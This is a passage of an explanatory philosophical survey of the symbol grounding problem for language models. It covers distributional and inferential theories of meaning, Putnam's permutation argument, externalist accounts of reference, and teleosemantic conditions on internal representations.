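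Entailment is a relation between sentences, so a learner could know that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" without knowing which animals the sentences are about. Whether such relations are enough for meaning is a separate dispute, and Bender and Koller would say they are not.

### Borrowing, circumventing or cheating

Harnad (2025) agrees that language models are not grounded, but he was surprised by how well they work. In *Language writ large*, he writes that ChatGPT doesn't understand, and that we don't understand how it can do what it does. He attributes part of its success to the amount of text, all written by people whose words are grounded. He also suggests that language itself contains "benign 'biases'", regularities that appear only at this scale and let a model do more with the text than anyone expected.

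He calls these suggestions hunches. He considers it central to language that we can recombine a limited number of words into endlessly many statements. People who have seen zebras have described them as striped, as animals and as relatives of horses, and each description can combine with others about stripes, animals and horses. A system that learns these combinations can say many true things about zebras that nobody wrote in quite that form.

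Harnad's 2024 preprint of the paper is written as a dialogue with GPT-4, whose replies agree that it lacks conscious comprehension. These replies are not evidence for his view, because a model trained on what people write about language models could produce them whether or not they were true.

In December 2025 the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who had earlier set the strict condition on grounding with Taddeo, returned to the problem with two co-authors. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem and don't solve it. They compare two routes from a question to an answer. On the human route, a person consults reliable texts and interprets them. On the other, the person prompts a model and interprets its output. Their central definition picks out the situations in which the model can stand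 in for the texts:

H* = {h ∈ H | P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)}

H is the set of situations in which someone has a question. P_human(h) contains everything an ideally careful person could conclude from the texts in situation h, and P_AI(h) contains everything people take the model's answer to mean. The answer is sound if the texts support everything in P_AI(h), and H* is the set of situations in which the model's answer is sound.

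In an example from Floridi and colleagues, Alice asks what the main inputs of photosynthesis are, and the texts support light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is sound but incomplete. They would call "light, carbon dioxide and soil" a hallucination, because the texts don't support soil as an input. Refusing to answer is always sound, because a refusal contains no claims that need support. A false answer can be sound if the texts contain the same mistake, and a true answer can be unsound if the texts don't support it. They mention a customer-service chatbot at the payments company Klarna that gave correct programming advice, which counts as a failure because nothing in the company's own material supported it.

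Floridi and colleagues' argument about grounding depends on another part of their diagram, the arrow x: H → W, which represents people's direct connection to the world. W is the set of possible states of the world. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen snow. The model's route has no such arrow. The model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France, and its readers then take its output to be about Paris. They argue that outside H* the model hallucinates because it can't check a likely-sounding sentence against the world.

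The diagram illustrates this position clearly but doesn't prove it. Floridi and colleagues left the arrow out of the model's route because they already believed that models lack experience. The definition of H* doesn't mention the arrow, so a model could give sound answers to every question without the arrow. The explanation of hallucinations is also incomplete. Most of us rely entirely on what others have written about where Canberra is, yet we invent capital cities much less readily than models do.

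Harnad in effect answered the last point in a reply to the paper that same month. He agrees that language models rely on other people's grounding, but says that people who learn from books do not, because they build on words they have already grounded through experience, and a language model has no such words. He therefore considers "circumventing" too kind a term and calls what the models do cheating on the Turing test, with "a superhuman database of crib notes".

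Models memorise some passages, but much of what they write is new, so the comparison with crib notes is misleading if it suggests that a model looks its answers up. Harnad's point about building on grounded words is more useful. It implies, as he accepts, that a teacher's words don't have to be grounded. If you have seen horses and stripes, a chatbot can teach you what a zebra is, even if the words mean nothing to it.

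### What sensors would change

Each of these arguments needs a different premise about the learner, and giving a model a camera or a body affects them differently.

| Argument | What it assumes about the learner | With a camera | With a body that can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | It receives only form | Lapses, at least in part | Lapses, at least in part |
| Merrill and colleagues, on assertions | It learns only whether expressions are equal, in finitely many cases | Theorem no longer applies as it stands | Theorem no longer applies as it stands |
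| Harnad | It can't act on the things its words name | Still holds | Lapses if it can do what people do |
| Floridi and colleagues | It has representations of the world but no experience of it | Still holds | Still holds, in their view |

Bender and Koller allowed that a system could learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that those data reveal people's intents. A video of someone asking for the salt and then receiving it reveals a lot about that person's intent. Their original argument therefore doesn't apply to today's leading models, which also learn from images. It still applies to text-only models and to any intents that the images don't reveal.

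Merrill and colleagues left open what would happen if a learner had several kinds of information. A camera would remove the obstacle they described only if it revealed the hidden number. If it provided only finitely many more clues, the learner could face the same difficulty again.

Harnad thinks a camera isn't enough, because a grounded system must also act on things, and he calls even the arrow x "a pale abstraction" of this. But some learners probably don't need to act on what they talk about. People with severe paralysis from birth can learn to talk about things they have never handled, though most of them can still direct their gaze and get other people to act for them. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats understanding as a matter of degree, and assumes that adding images or sound to a language model gives it a shallow kind. On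 that view, a camera would help somewhat, but it is an open question whether more such input would lead to understanding like ours.

Floridi and colleagues don't think sensors would help today's systems. They count a photograph as more human content because people made it with a device, and they say that even a robot processes only representations of what its sensors pick up. But when a person sees and touches snow, the brain also works on signals from the eyes and skin, not on the snow itself. Floridi and colleagues answer that people experience the snow while the robot does not. If that is the difference, their argument depends on a claim about consciousness, and it would apply equally to a robot never trained on text.

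## Arguments that meaning lies in use and in relations among words

Bender and Koller's argument depends on defining meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language. Many linguists and philosophers think a word's meaning lies mostly in how it relates to other words, or in how people use it. If they are right, text contains much of what a learner needs to learn meaning. Researchers have long disagreed about this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of natural language processing researchers agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

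### The company a word keeps

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words used in similar contexts are likely to have similar meanings. The linguist J. R. Firth expressed the same idea as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls Harris's proposal the distributional hypothesis and describes how researchers turned it into a method.

The method starts by counting how often a word occurs near certain other words. In an example from *Mathematical Foundations for a Compositional Distributional Model of Meaning* (2010), "dog" occurs near "eat" 6 times, near "sleep" 5 times and near "run" 7 times. The other two rows here are invented.

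| | eat | sleep | run |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| cat | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| car | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Each row is a vector. A common measure of how similar two vectors are is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

For "dog" and "cat", the top of the fraction is 6×5 + 5×8 + 7×3 = 91. The vectors' lengths are √110 and √98, whose product is about 103.8, so the similarity is about 0.88. For "cat" and "car" it is only 0.30. The calculation puts "cat" closer to "dog" than to "car", although the only information it uses is which words occur together.

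This works surprisingly well with real text. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) describes a 2003 program that used such vectors to answer synonym questions from a test of English as a foreign language. The program scored 92.5%, compared with a human average of 64.5%. Language models learn their vectors by predicting text rather than by counting, but they rely on the same kind of evidence.

Similar contexts are still only a rough guide to meaning. "Hot" and "cold" both occur near "soup", "weather" and "water", but they are opposites. Someone who knows both words can infer that cold soup isn't hot and that heating it would make it hot.

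### Conceptual role

Conceptual role semantics builds on such inferences. It holds that a concept's meaning lies largely in its connections to other concepts. "And" is the clearest case. You can infer A from "A and B", and you can infer B from it too. If you have A and B separately, you can infer "A and B". Any symbol that supports these inferences means "and", whatever its shape.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the theory to language models. They borrow the philosopher Ned Block's example of the equation f = m · a, which relates force, mass and acceleration to each other without exactly defining them. Most people can say little about what forces and masses ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation are not meaningless.

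Piantadosi and Hill use several examples to argue that reference is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. Nothing could be a perpetual motion machine, and nobody is king of San Francisco, but we understand both phrases. We can even reason that such a king would live in the Presidio, a former army base in the city. Reference is not sufficient because "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet people who used both expressions once thought they named different things. People can also use a word meaningfully without being able to fully identify its referent, as they did with "water" long before anyone could have identified it by its chemical composition.

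Their best example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps larger than a house for very large packages, and stamps that intelligent ants make out of pheromones. Nobody thinks of all these possibilities when learning the word. They count as stamps because people or ants use them as stamps, which roughly means paying for them and attaching them to letters so that the letters are delivered. When credit cards were introduced, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

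Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts, like their intents, affect what they write. They also point to AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes. It often arranges a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although it has never been shown a zinc ion.

Examples without referents, such as "perpetual motion machine", don't show that a language could have meaning if none of its words referred to anything. The phrase is made of words that we can apply to real things, so Harnad could say that it inherits its grounding from them, as "zebra" does from "horse" and "stripes". Piantadosi and Hill don't claim that such a language could have meaning. They treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. They accept that Bender and Koller's octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like, and claim only that it has some of the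 meaning.

Millière and Buckner point out that in Block's own theory, conceptual roles connect sensory inputs to behavioural outputs, and language models have neither in any straightforward sense. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly argues that even under inferentialism, the view that meaning comes from inference, a word like "cat" requires some interaction with the world.

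Another objection is that if all of a word's connections contribute to its meaning, any change to the network changes every meaning in it. You and I would then never mean the same thing by "dog", since we believe different things about dogs. *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* (2024) replies that people need only similar meanings to communicate, and that vectors let us measure the similarity. Suppose the vector for "dog" counts how often the word occurs near "eat", "sleep" and "run". One more occurrence near "eat" changes the vector from (6, 5, 7) to (7, 5, 7), and the similarity between the two is 0.997. This is a good reply, although the calculation assumes that those three words have kept their own meanings.

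Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore also questioned how inferential theories could separate a word's meaning from people's beliefs about the thing it names. "All bachelors are unmarried" seems to be part of what "bachelor" means, while "brown cows are dangerous" seems to be only an opinion about cows. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) observes that a language model learns both in the same way, from patterns in text. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why someone who believes brown cows are dangerous still seems to mean the same thing by "cow" as other people do.

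### Rules for using words

Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, argues that the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to language models. He thinks it arises only if we make one of two assumptions. The first is that thinking consists of manipulating symbols in an inner language of thought, as Fodor held. Nobody speaks this language, so we would have to explain how its symbols connect to things. The second is a correspondence theory of meaning, in which expressions get their meaning by corresponding to things outside language. Gubelmann rejects the first for language models and the second for language in general.

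His alternative, drawn mainly from the philosopher Robert Brandom, is that meaning comes from the norms a community applies to what people say. If you claim that the earth is flat, you have to justify yourself when someone mentions photographs from space. If your claim stands, it entitles you to make others, such as the claim that nobody can fly around the world. A word's meaning is the difference it makes to what you commit yourself to by using it. "This ball is red" commits you to saying that the ball is not white all over, but "This ball is old" does not. People follow these norms when they write, which leaves patterns in the text that a model can learn.

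Gubelmann saw no reason to think that language models have a language of thought. Fodor had proposed one for people because they can produce endless new sentences and their thoughts are systematically related. Gubelmann found no solid evidence of either ability in language models, but said he would have to reconsider if later research gave decisive reasons to posit such a language. That part of his argument has become weaker. Millière and Buckner describe transformers that learned, on artificial data, to attach values to variables, a basic operation of symbolic computation. Researchers still dispute whether this amounts to a language of thought.

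The other part depends on whether norms of use can replace connections to things. The norms for "This is a dog" relate it to other sentences and also determine when you may say it while pointing at an animal. Gubelmann acknowledges that inferentialists have to account for such observation statements. A text-only model can learn which sentences support which others, but its training doesn't include applying them to perceived objects. On this view, the grounding problem is smaller but still unsolved.

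Gubelmann also doesn't conclude that models understand language. In a May 2024 talk, Gubelmann said that models act in accordance with rules without following them, because they can't decide to break a rule, for instance by lying. Models can write falsehoods when prompted to, so the argument depends on what counts as a decision.

### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, makes the more limited claim that a lack of senses doesn't prevent language models from thinking. He doesn't argue that they do think.

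Chalmers asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. A historical forerunner is the "floating man" of the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who is created fully formed in empty space, sees and feels nothing, and still knows he exists. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers needs a more extreme case. He suggests an AI system that thinks only about arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and he argues we should accept it as possible unless we find a reason not to.

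Chalmers then considers several theories that might supply a reason. For example, some philosophers hold that concepts consist partly of sensory experience, and others that thought depends on the body or the environment. He finds each theory plausible for some thoughts but not for all. Seeing red may be part of the concept of red, but it is much harder to say which experience is part of the concept of two.

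According to Chalmers, a pure thinker could have the concepts of logic and arithmetic, as well as *I*, *object*, *cause* and *law*. It could form scientific hypotheses, such as that there are three quantities related by certain laws. It couldn't fully grasp *red*, *loud* or *painful*, or concepts of bodily actions such as dancing. It also couldn't use "that" in thought to pick out something perceived. It could describe space mathematically but would lack the part of our concept that comes from perceiving space. With language, it could acquire concepts such as *Obama* and *water* from other people, but it still wouldn't fully grasp *red*.

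Chalmers's argument is persuasive against the claim that all thought requires senses. It is less likely to persuade someone who doubts that the arithmetic system is thinking about numbers. Searle would say that the system only manipulates numerals, and imagining it more vividly doesn't settle who is right.

### A pattern that fits many worlds

The most serious objection to locating meaning in relations among words is that the same pattern of relations fits many worlds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that we can change what words refer to without changing which sentences are true.

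Suppose a world contains only a furry cat on a mat and a red cherry on a tree. We swap the referents of "the cat" and "the cherry" and adjust the other expressions to match.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the cat" | the cat | the cherry |
| "the cherry" | the cherry | the cat |
| "the mat" | the mat | the mat |
| "the tree" | the tree | the tree |
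| "is furry" | true of the cat | true of the cherry |
| "is red" | true of the cherry | true of the cat |
| "is on" | relates cat to mat, cherry to tree | relates cherry to mat, cat to tree |

"The cat is on the mat" is true in the ordinary interpretation. In the swapped one, "the cat" refers to the cherry and "is on" relates the cherry to the mat, so the sentence is still true even though the cherry is still hanging from the tree. "The cat is red" is false in both interpretations.

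This works for every sentence. Let π be the exchange, so that π(cat) = cherry, π(cherry) = cat, and everything else stays the same. If F is the set of things a predicate applies to, then:

x ∈ F ↔ π(x) ∈ π(F)

An object is in the original set exactly when its replacement is in the adjusted set. The same holds for pairs of objects, so the method also covers relations such as "is on". Words like "not", "and" and "every" build longer sentences from these simple ones, so the longer sentences keep their truth values too. Putnam also extended the method to other possible situations, so that reinterpreting a sentence doesn't change its truth value in any of them. Even a learner who knew every true sentence couldn't tell from those sentences alone whether "cat" refers to cats or cherries, and a language model has only the sentences people happened to write.

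In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) applies a similar argument to language models. He imagines two communities in different worlds that share no concepts but use the same words with the same probabilities. A model trained on one community's text couldn't tell which community's concepts the words express. But Nissani assumes that two such communities could exist, which is far from obvious. People who talk about cherries write about picking and eating them, and it is hard to imagine another community with ordinary but entirely different concepts producing the same statistics. Putnam's exchange doesn't require such a coincidence, but it reinterprets "is on" as a relation that no community would naturally talk about.

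The mathematician Max Newman had raised the underlying difficulty in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who held that science reveals only the structure of the world behind our perceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains that any large enough collection of things can have a given structure. Suppose we know only that some relation connects a first thing to a second and the second to a third. A teapot, Napoleon and the Eiffel Tower fit this description, because we can define a relation that connects only the teapot to Napoleon and Napoleon to the tower. So we have learned little more than that at least three things exist.

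Newman's objection also threatens Chalmers's pure thinker. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, the thinker's hypothesis about three quantities implies almost nothing about the world. The hypothesis implies more if the quantities must be related by genuine laws, but then much depends on whether a being without senses could have the concept of a law.

### What could rule out the other worlds

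One reply is that the real pattern of relations is too complex and irregular for rival interpretations to fit. Suppose "is on" has its ordinary meaning. In the world with one cat and one cherry, we can still exchange the cat with the cherry and the mat with the tree, and every sentence about what is on what keeps its truth value. But if we hang a second cherry on the tree, the exchange fails, because the tree now has two things on it and the mat has only one. A real vocabulary has far more irregularities like this. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2017 method that matched the word vectors of different languages well enough to translate between them, without using any example translations. This would be impossible if the vectors matched equally well in many ways.

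The reply is strong if "is on" has a fixed meaning, but Putnam's exchange also changes that meaning. Adding a second cherry, or a million more facts, would not prevent this. We would still need a reason to interpret "is on" as the ordinary relation rather than the adjusted one.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) places the reason in the world itself, because he thinks some things and classes are naturally better candidates for reference than others. The silver things form a better class than the metal things, which form a better one than the green things, and the "grue" things are worse still. A scattered object made up of the coffee in his cup, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe is a poor candidate, though he can still refer to it. On this view, being on something is a better candidate than the adjusted relation, and few people would deny that it is.

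It is less clear that this works for the whole vocabulary. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that many everyday words might need "grue-like" definitions in terms of what is most fundamental in nature. It also notes that "dragon" is close to the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, even though dragons don't exist. Two languages can therefore share a pattern that does not come from the world.

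Another reply is that a few anchors, words connected directly to things, would fix what the other words refer to. Suppose a learner in the original four-object world knows from experience what "is red" and "is on" mean, and knows which sentences are true. The cherry must be the red thing, and the tree is whatever the cherry is on. The cat is the only other thing that is on something, and the mat is what it is on. The two anchored words thus fix the referents of the other four. Lewis describes a detective who does something similar, introducing "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. The detective can do this only because the words in the description already refer to things.

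Putnam objected to proposals like this that saying "red" refers to whatever causes us to see red only adds another sentence, in which "causes" can be reinterpreted as well. Lewis replied that the proposal requires that the causal connection exist, not that we accept a sentence about it, and a connection can't be reinterpreted as a sentence can. This seems right, and it makes anchors the best reply for systems that have them. A multimodal model gets candidate anchors from images. A text-only model has direct contact only with text, which might anchor "comma" or "sentence" but is only distantly connected to cats.

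The way a system uses a pattern could also rule out rival interpretations. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) argues that matching structures are too common to create representations by themselves, so the match must also help explain how the system succeeds at something. A rat has brain cells that respond to particular places, and the connections between the cells match the layout of its surroundings. If the rat uses this match to find the shortest route to food, that is a reason to say the cells represent those places rather than something else with the same structure. Williams thinks text-only models might meet this condition, but this is harder to show because their tasks seem to be about text.

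A last reply is that the argument applies equally to people. Putnam aimed it at human language, and nobody concludes from it that we might be talking about cherries whenever we say "cat". Lewis found that conclusion so incredible that he thought something must fix reference, even if we don't know what. The argument therefore can't show by itself that people refer and models don't. But it also doesn't show that models refer, because whatever fixes reference for people may be something a text-only model lacks.

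### Which words these views explain

These views work best for logical words. The permutation leaves "and" and "not" unchanged, and the meaning of these words seems to consist entirely of the inferences they allow. The views work almost as well for mathematical words. If we exchanged 3 and 8 and adjusted addition, multiplication and everything else to match, mathematicians would lose nothing, since they care about how numbers relate and not which objects they are. Chalmers's view is also strongest here. A learner needs more than these relations only to apply numbers, for example to count the cups on a table.

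Gubelmann's view fits social words, such as "contract" and "postage stamp", especially well, because a community's rules make something a contract. People write many of these rules down, so a model can learn much about contracts from text. But the rules also govern actions, such as signing and paying, and knowing how people write about these actions is only part of knowing the rules.

Perceptual words, such as "red" and "loud", are the hardest for all these views to explain. A text-only model can learn that red is closer to orange than to green, but Chalmers doesn't think this amounts to a full grasp of red, and Piantadosi and Hill accept that appearance can be part of a word's role. "Cat" and "water" fall in between. Much of what we know about cats consists of relations that a model can learn from text, but those relations don't by themselves make the word refer to cats.

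## Arguments that a model's words refer through speakers, history and training

If relations among words don't make "cat" refer to cats, something outside the text might. According to externalism about reference, what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from and who else uses it. Philosophers developed this view in the 1970s to explain how people's words refer, but it requires so little of a speaker that a language model's words could refer too.

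### Names, experts and an ant

In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued that we can trace a name back to something like a baptism. Parents name a baby, their friends learn the name from them, and other people learn it from the friends. Someone far along this chain can refer to the person while knowing almost nothing about them, or even while having only false beliefs about them.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general words, which he called the division of linguistic labour. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart. He also imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a chemical called XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have said the same things about "water", but each community's word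 referred to its own liquid. This gives externalists an answer to Nissani's case of two communities that use the same words with the same probabilities for different things. A model's words come from only one of the communities, even if nothing in the text shows which.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that a mark does not refer to something just because it looks like a picture or a word. He imagined an ant whose trail in the sand looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw him, so Putnam denied that the line depicts him, though we can see it that way. He thought the same would be true if the ant had traced the letters of Churchill's name. A sceptic could say that a language model's output is like the ant's trail.

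### Inheriting a name from other people

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a model's output differs from the ant's line because its words have a history. The ant's line resembles Churchill by chance, whereas a model writes "Churchill" because people wrote about Churchill. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, recounts their example of Luke, who reads a one-sentence article, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved this, and Luke knows nothing else about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. But he has said something false about Peano, so he must have referred to him. If Luke can refer to Peano while knowing so little about him, a model may be able to as well.

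The argument fits how we treat models' mistakes. When a model writes that Peano was born in Australia, we say it got Peano's birthplace wrong, which makes sense only if the name refers to him.

Putnam would have disagreed. In the book that contains his ant example, he considered a machine that converses perfectly but has no senses, and denied that it refers to apples. He thought its connection to apples through its programmers was too weak, and pointed out that it would go on talking about apples in the same way if they all ceased to exist. But Luke would also go on talking about Peano in the same way whatever had happened to Peano, who died in 1932. So this insensitivity can't rule out reference for names, though it may for words like "apple".

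Kripke's own account raises a more serious objection. He remarked that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor, although the name reached them through the usual chain. As Ostertag emphasises, Kripke therefore required more than causal contact with earlier uses, since each new speaker must also intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they learned it from.

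Common names show why something like this intention matters. The training data contain text about thousands of people called John Smith, so thousands of chains lead to the name. When a person says "John Smith", their intention picks out one of them. A prompt about the explorer who met Pocahontas can also pick out one for a model, but if a model produces the name without such context, it isn't clear what would connect the name to one John Smith rather than another.

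Models behave as if they distinguish between different uses of the same name. If a user introduces an aardvark called Napoleon, a model can discuss what the aardvark eats, and when asked about Napoleon in a new conversation, it will write about the French emperor. If a person did this, we would say they intended to refer to the aardvark in the first case and the emperor in the second. Whether a model has such intentions depends on whether intending requires more than behaving in the right way.

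### Water and oxygen

Mandelkern and Linzen hoped to avoid the question of intentions by explaining a word's reference through its history alone. Ostertag argues that history alone can't determine what even people's words refer to. An externalist can say that "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ because H₂O played a part in the word's history and XYZ did not. But this doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone ever named, drank or discussed also contained oxygen, so oxygen has the same place in the word's history as H₂O.

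An externalist might add that we defer to chemists, who use "water" strictly for pure H₂O, but Ostertag replies that chemists' use of the word varies with context. A chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept ordinary water, but the same request in an isotope-sensitive experiment means something more exact. We would therefore have to defer to the right uses by the right experts, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without beliefs and intentions.

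This is a good argument against the idea that a bare causal history fixes reference, but it leaves room for a model to inherit reference that people have fixed. The history of "water" includes people who wanted a word for the stuff they drank, not for one of its components. If their intentions fixed what the word refers to, a model could use it with that reference, unless the model also needs an intention of its own. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle would stop models from referring if they can have such intentions, or if people don't need them, but doubts that either is true.

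Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch (2024) deny that deferring to other speakers is essential to reference. Cappelen and Josh Dever had argued earlier, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), that because philosophers devised externalist theories by studying people, some features of the theories may reflect how people happen to refer rather than what reference is. They try to remove those features and apply the rest to AI. For example, they imagine a program called SmartCredit that classes a loan applicant as "high risk", and argue that this output can be about the applicant's credit risk even though nothing in the program resembles a human speaker's thoughts.

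The strategy rightly avoids assuming that reference needs everything people have, but it needs a reason to count a feature as merely human. If the intention to preserve reference separates the emperor from the aardvark, we can't discard it without replacing it. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* looks to the designers for a replacement. It rejects the philosopher Steffen Koch's proposal that models join human chains of communication, and argues that their outputs can still be true or false because programmers designed the systems to give true answers to questions. On this view the meaning is real but derived from the designers, so it would not satisfy Harnad, who asked for meaning that belongs to the system itself.

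### Libraries, librarians and new names

A book refers to Churchill only because its author did. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) asked in a paper's title whether language models are "more like libraries or like librarians", meaning whether they only pass on what people have written or also have things to say themselves. They call the library view "bibliotechnism", and they first defend it against the objection that models write new sentences. A new sentence can inherit its meaning from human text because the meanings of its words and constructions can all come from there.

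New names are harder for the library view to explain. Suppose you ask a kitchen robot's language model to name your chipped cup, and it proposes "Wendeline". It then writes, "Wendeline is in the cupboard." This sentence seems to be about the cup, and it is false if the cup is in the sink. But no person had ever called the cup Wendeline, so there was no chain of human use linking the name to the cup.

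We could still trace the reference to people in two ways. You asked for the name and accepted it, so perhaps you did the naming. Or the description "your chipped cup" fixed the reference, and the model inherited each word of that description from people, much as Lewis's detective used ordinary words to introduce "Jack the Ripper". The second explanation also covers cases with no human reader. A model that coordinates hundreds of other agents, as Claude Fable 5.2 can, might use a description to name a new part of a program, then use the name in instructions that only those agents read. However, a model that introduces a name by description is doing something that speakers do and libraries don't.

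Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has such attitudes if and only if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well. An interpretationist could then say that the model intended to name the cup. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this does not require consciousness or even much intelligence, since interpretationism also allows very simple creatures to have attitudes. Harnad and Searle would reject interpretationism for that reason. The case of new names therefore seriously challenges the library view, but it supports intentions in models only for someone who already accepts a fairly undemanding account of intentions.

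### The vector grounding problem

These arguments all concern the words a model produces. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask instead about the states inside a model. Because a language model computes with vectors, they restate Harnad's problem as the question of whether those vectors can be about anything in the world, independently of how people interpret them. They first distinguish five things that researchers call grounding.

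| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it represents | "Dog" and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | A word and the same system's sensory or motor representations | "Football" and the sight of a pitch or the feel of a kick |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | Two people making sure they mean the same dog |
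| Epistemic | A word and stored information | "Dog" and a database of facts about dogs |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Relational grounding connects words only to other words, which is the circularity Harnad illustrates with a dictionary. Linking a word to a database helps only if the database is itself about something, and two speakers can agree on an interpretation only if their words already connect to the world.

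They also argue that sensorimotor grounding, which Harnad proposed as the solution, isn't enough. It connects one internal representation to another, so we still have to explain how the sensory one comes to be about a horse. They imagine a device that records everything a person sees, hears and does over a lifetime, and a model that learns to predict the next moment of such recordings. The model would link "dog" to barks, fur and the movements of stroking a dog. But like a text-only model, it would have learned from records that people produced, without meeting a dog.

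This is somewhat unfair to Harnad, whose system has sensors that respond to actual horses. But his proposal lacks an account of error. If a horse detector also responds to donkeys, something has to make it a faulty horse detector rather than an accurate detector of horses and donkeys.

### How a state can be wrong

Teleosemantics tries to explain misrepresentation in terms of biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals, which is why hearts exist today. A heart therefore malfunctions if it stops pumping, but not if it beats silently. The philosopher Ruth Millikan applied this to representation. On her account, organisms still have an internal state because of how it helped them in the past, and the state represents whatever had to be true for it to help in that way. Fred Dretske put more weight on information.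 Smoke carries information about fire without representing it, but when an organism learns to use an internal state because it indicates something, the state acquires the function of indicating that thing and can then misrepresent it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions from this tradition. The information condition is that a state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain. The selection condition is that evolution, learning or training must have kept the state because it carries that information. In a simple version, a state R represents a condition C only if:

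- P(C | R) > P(C), so C is more likely when R is active.
- Training kept R, or gave it its influence on the output, because of this.

To illustrate the conditions, suppose a model can answer questions about 100 mushroom species, 20 of them poisonous, and we find two internal states that become active for some species.

| | Active for poisonous species | Active for harmless species | Chance of poison when active |
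|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 18 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 82% |
| State B | 12 of 20 | 28 of 80 | 30% |

A species picked at random has a 20% chance of being poisonous, so both states carry some information about poison. Suppose that the people who compared the model's answers during preference training checked them against a reliable field guide. Answers that depended on state A were more often correct and won more comparisons, so training strengthened A's influence on what the model says about safety. State B becomes active when a question uses formal language, which is more common in questions about dangerous species. Training kept B because it helps the model match the user's tone.

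State A meets both conditions, so it represents a species as poisonous. When it stays inactive for the other two poisonous species, it misrepresents them. State B doesn't represent poison, because training did not keep it for carrying that information, so its inactivity for eight poisonous species is not an error.

According to teleosemantics, we can't find out what a state represents only by measuring what it correlates with, because we also have to know why it is there. If a model's weights matched those of our mushroom expert by accident, its states would have no history of selection, so on this theory they would represent nothing, even though the model would give the same answers. Many people will find this hard to believe, but the theory has the same consequence for a perfect accidental copy of a person.

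### What training selects for

On the information condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the training text carries traces of the world because people who deal with the world produced it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, applies informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation to language models. The selection condition is harder to meet because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and it fulfils this function when it gives a high probability to whatever a person wrote, true or false.

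They argue that preference training adds a further function, which is to track facts. Developers usually ask raters to favour answers that are honest as well as helpful and harmless. An answer about mushrooms is accurate only if the mushrooms are as it describes them, so training that rewards accuracy selects internal states that carry information about mushrooms. A model that sometimes hallucinates can still have states with this function. Many animals flee from predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator, but their alarm states still represent predators.

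They argue more tentatively that prediction alone can sometimes be enough. People can describe the same situation in a huge number of ways. If a spoon can be in three places and writers have 1,000 ways to report each, a network could memorise 3,000 sentences, or it could track the three locations and learn separately how people phrase things. The second method takes far less capacity, so training should favour internal states that track the locations. Their clearest case is a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello, which developed internal states for the pieces on the board. They limit this argument to restricted domains such as games, where exact rules connect the text to what it describes.

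They also think that a few examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard of success, for instance when a user shows a model several colour names with the numerical codes computers use for them and then asks for the code for another colour. This stretches the selection condition considerably, since the weights don't change and nothing from the exchange carries over to the next one.

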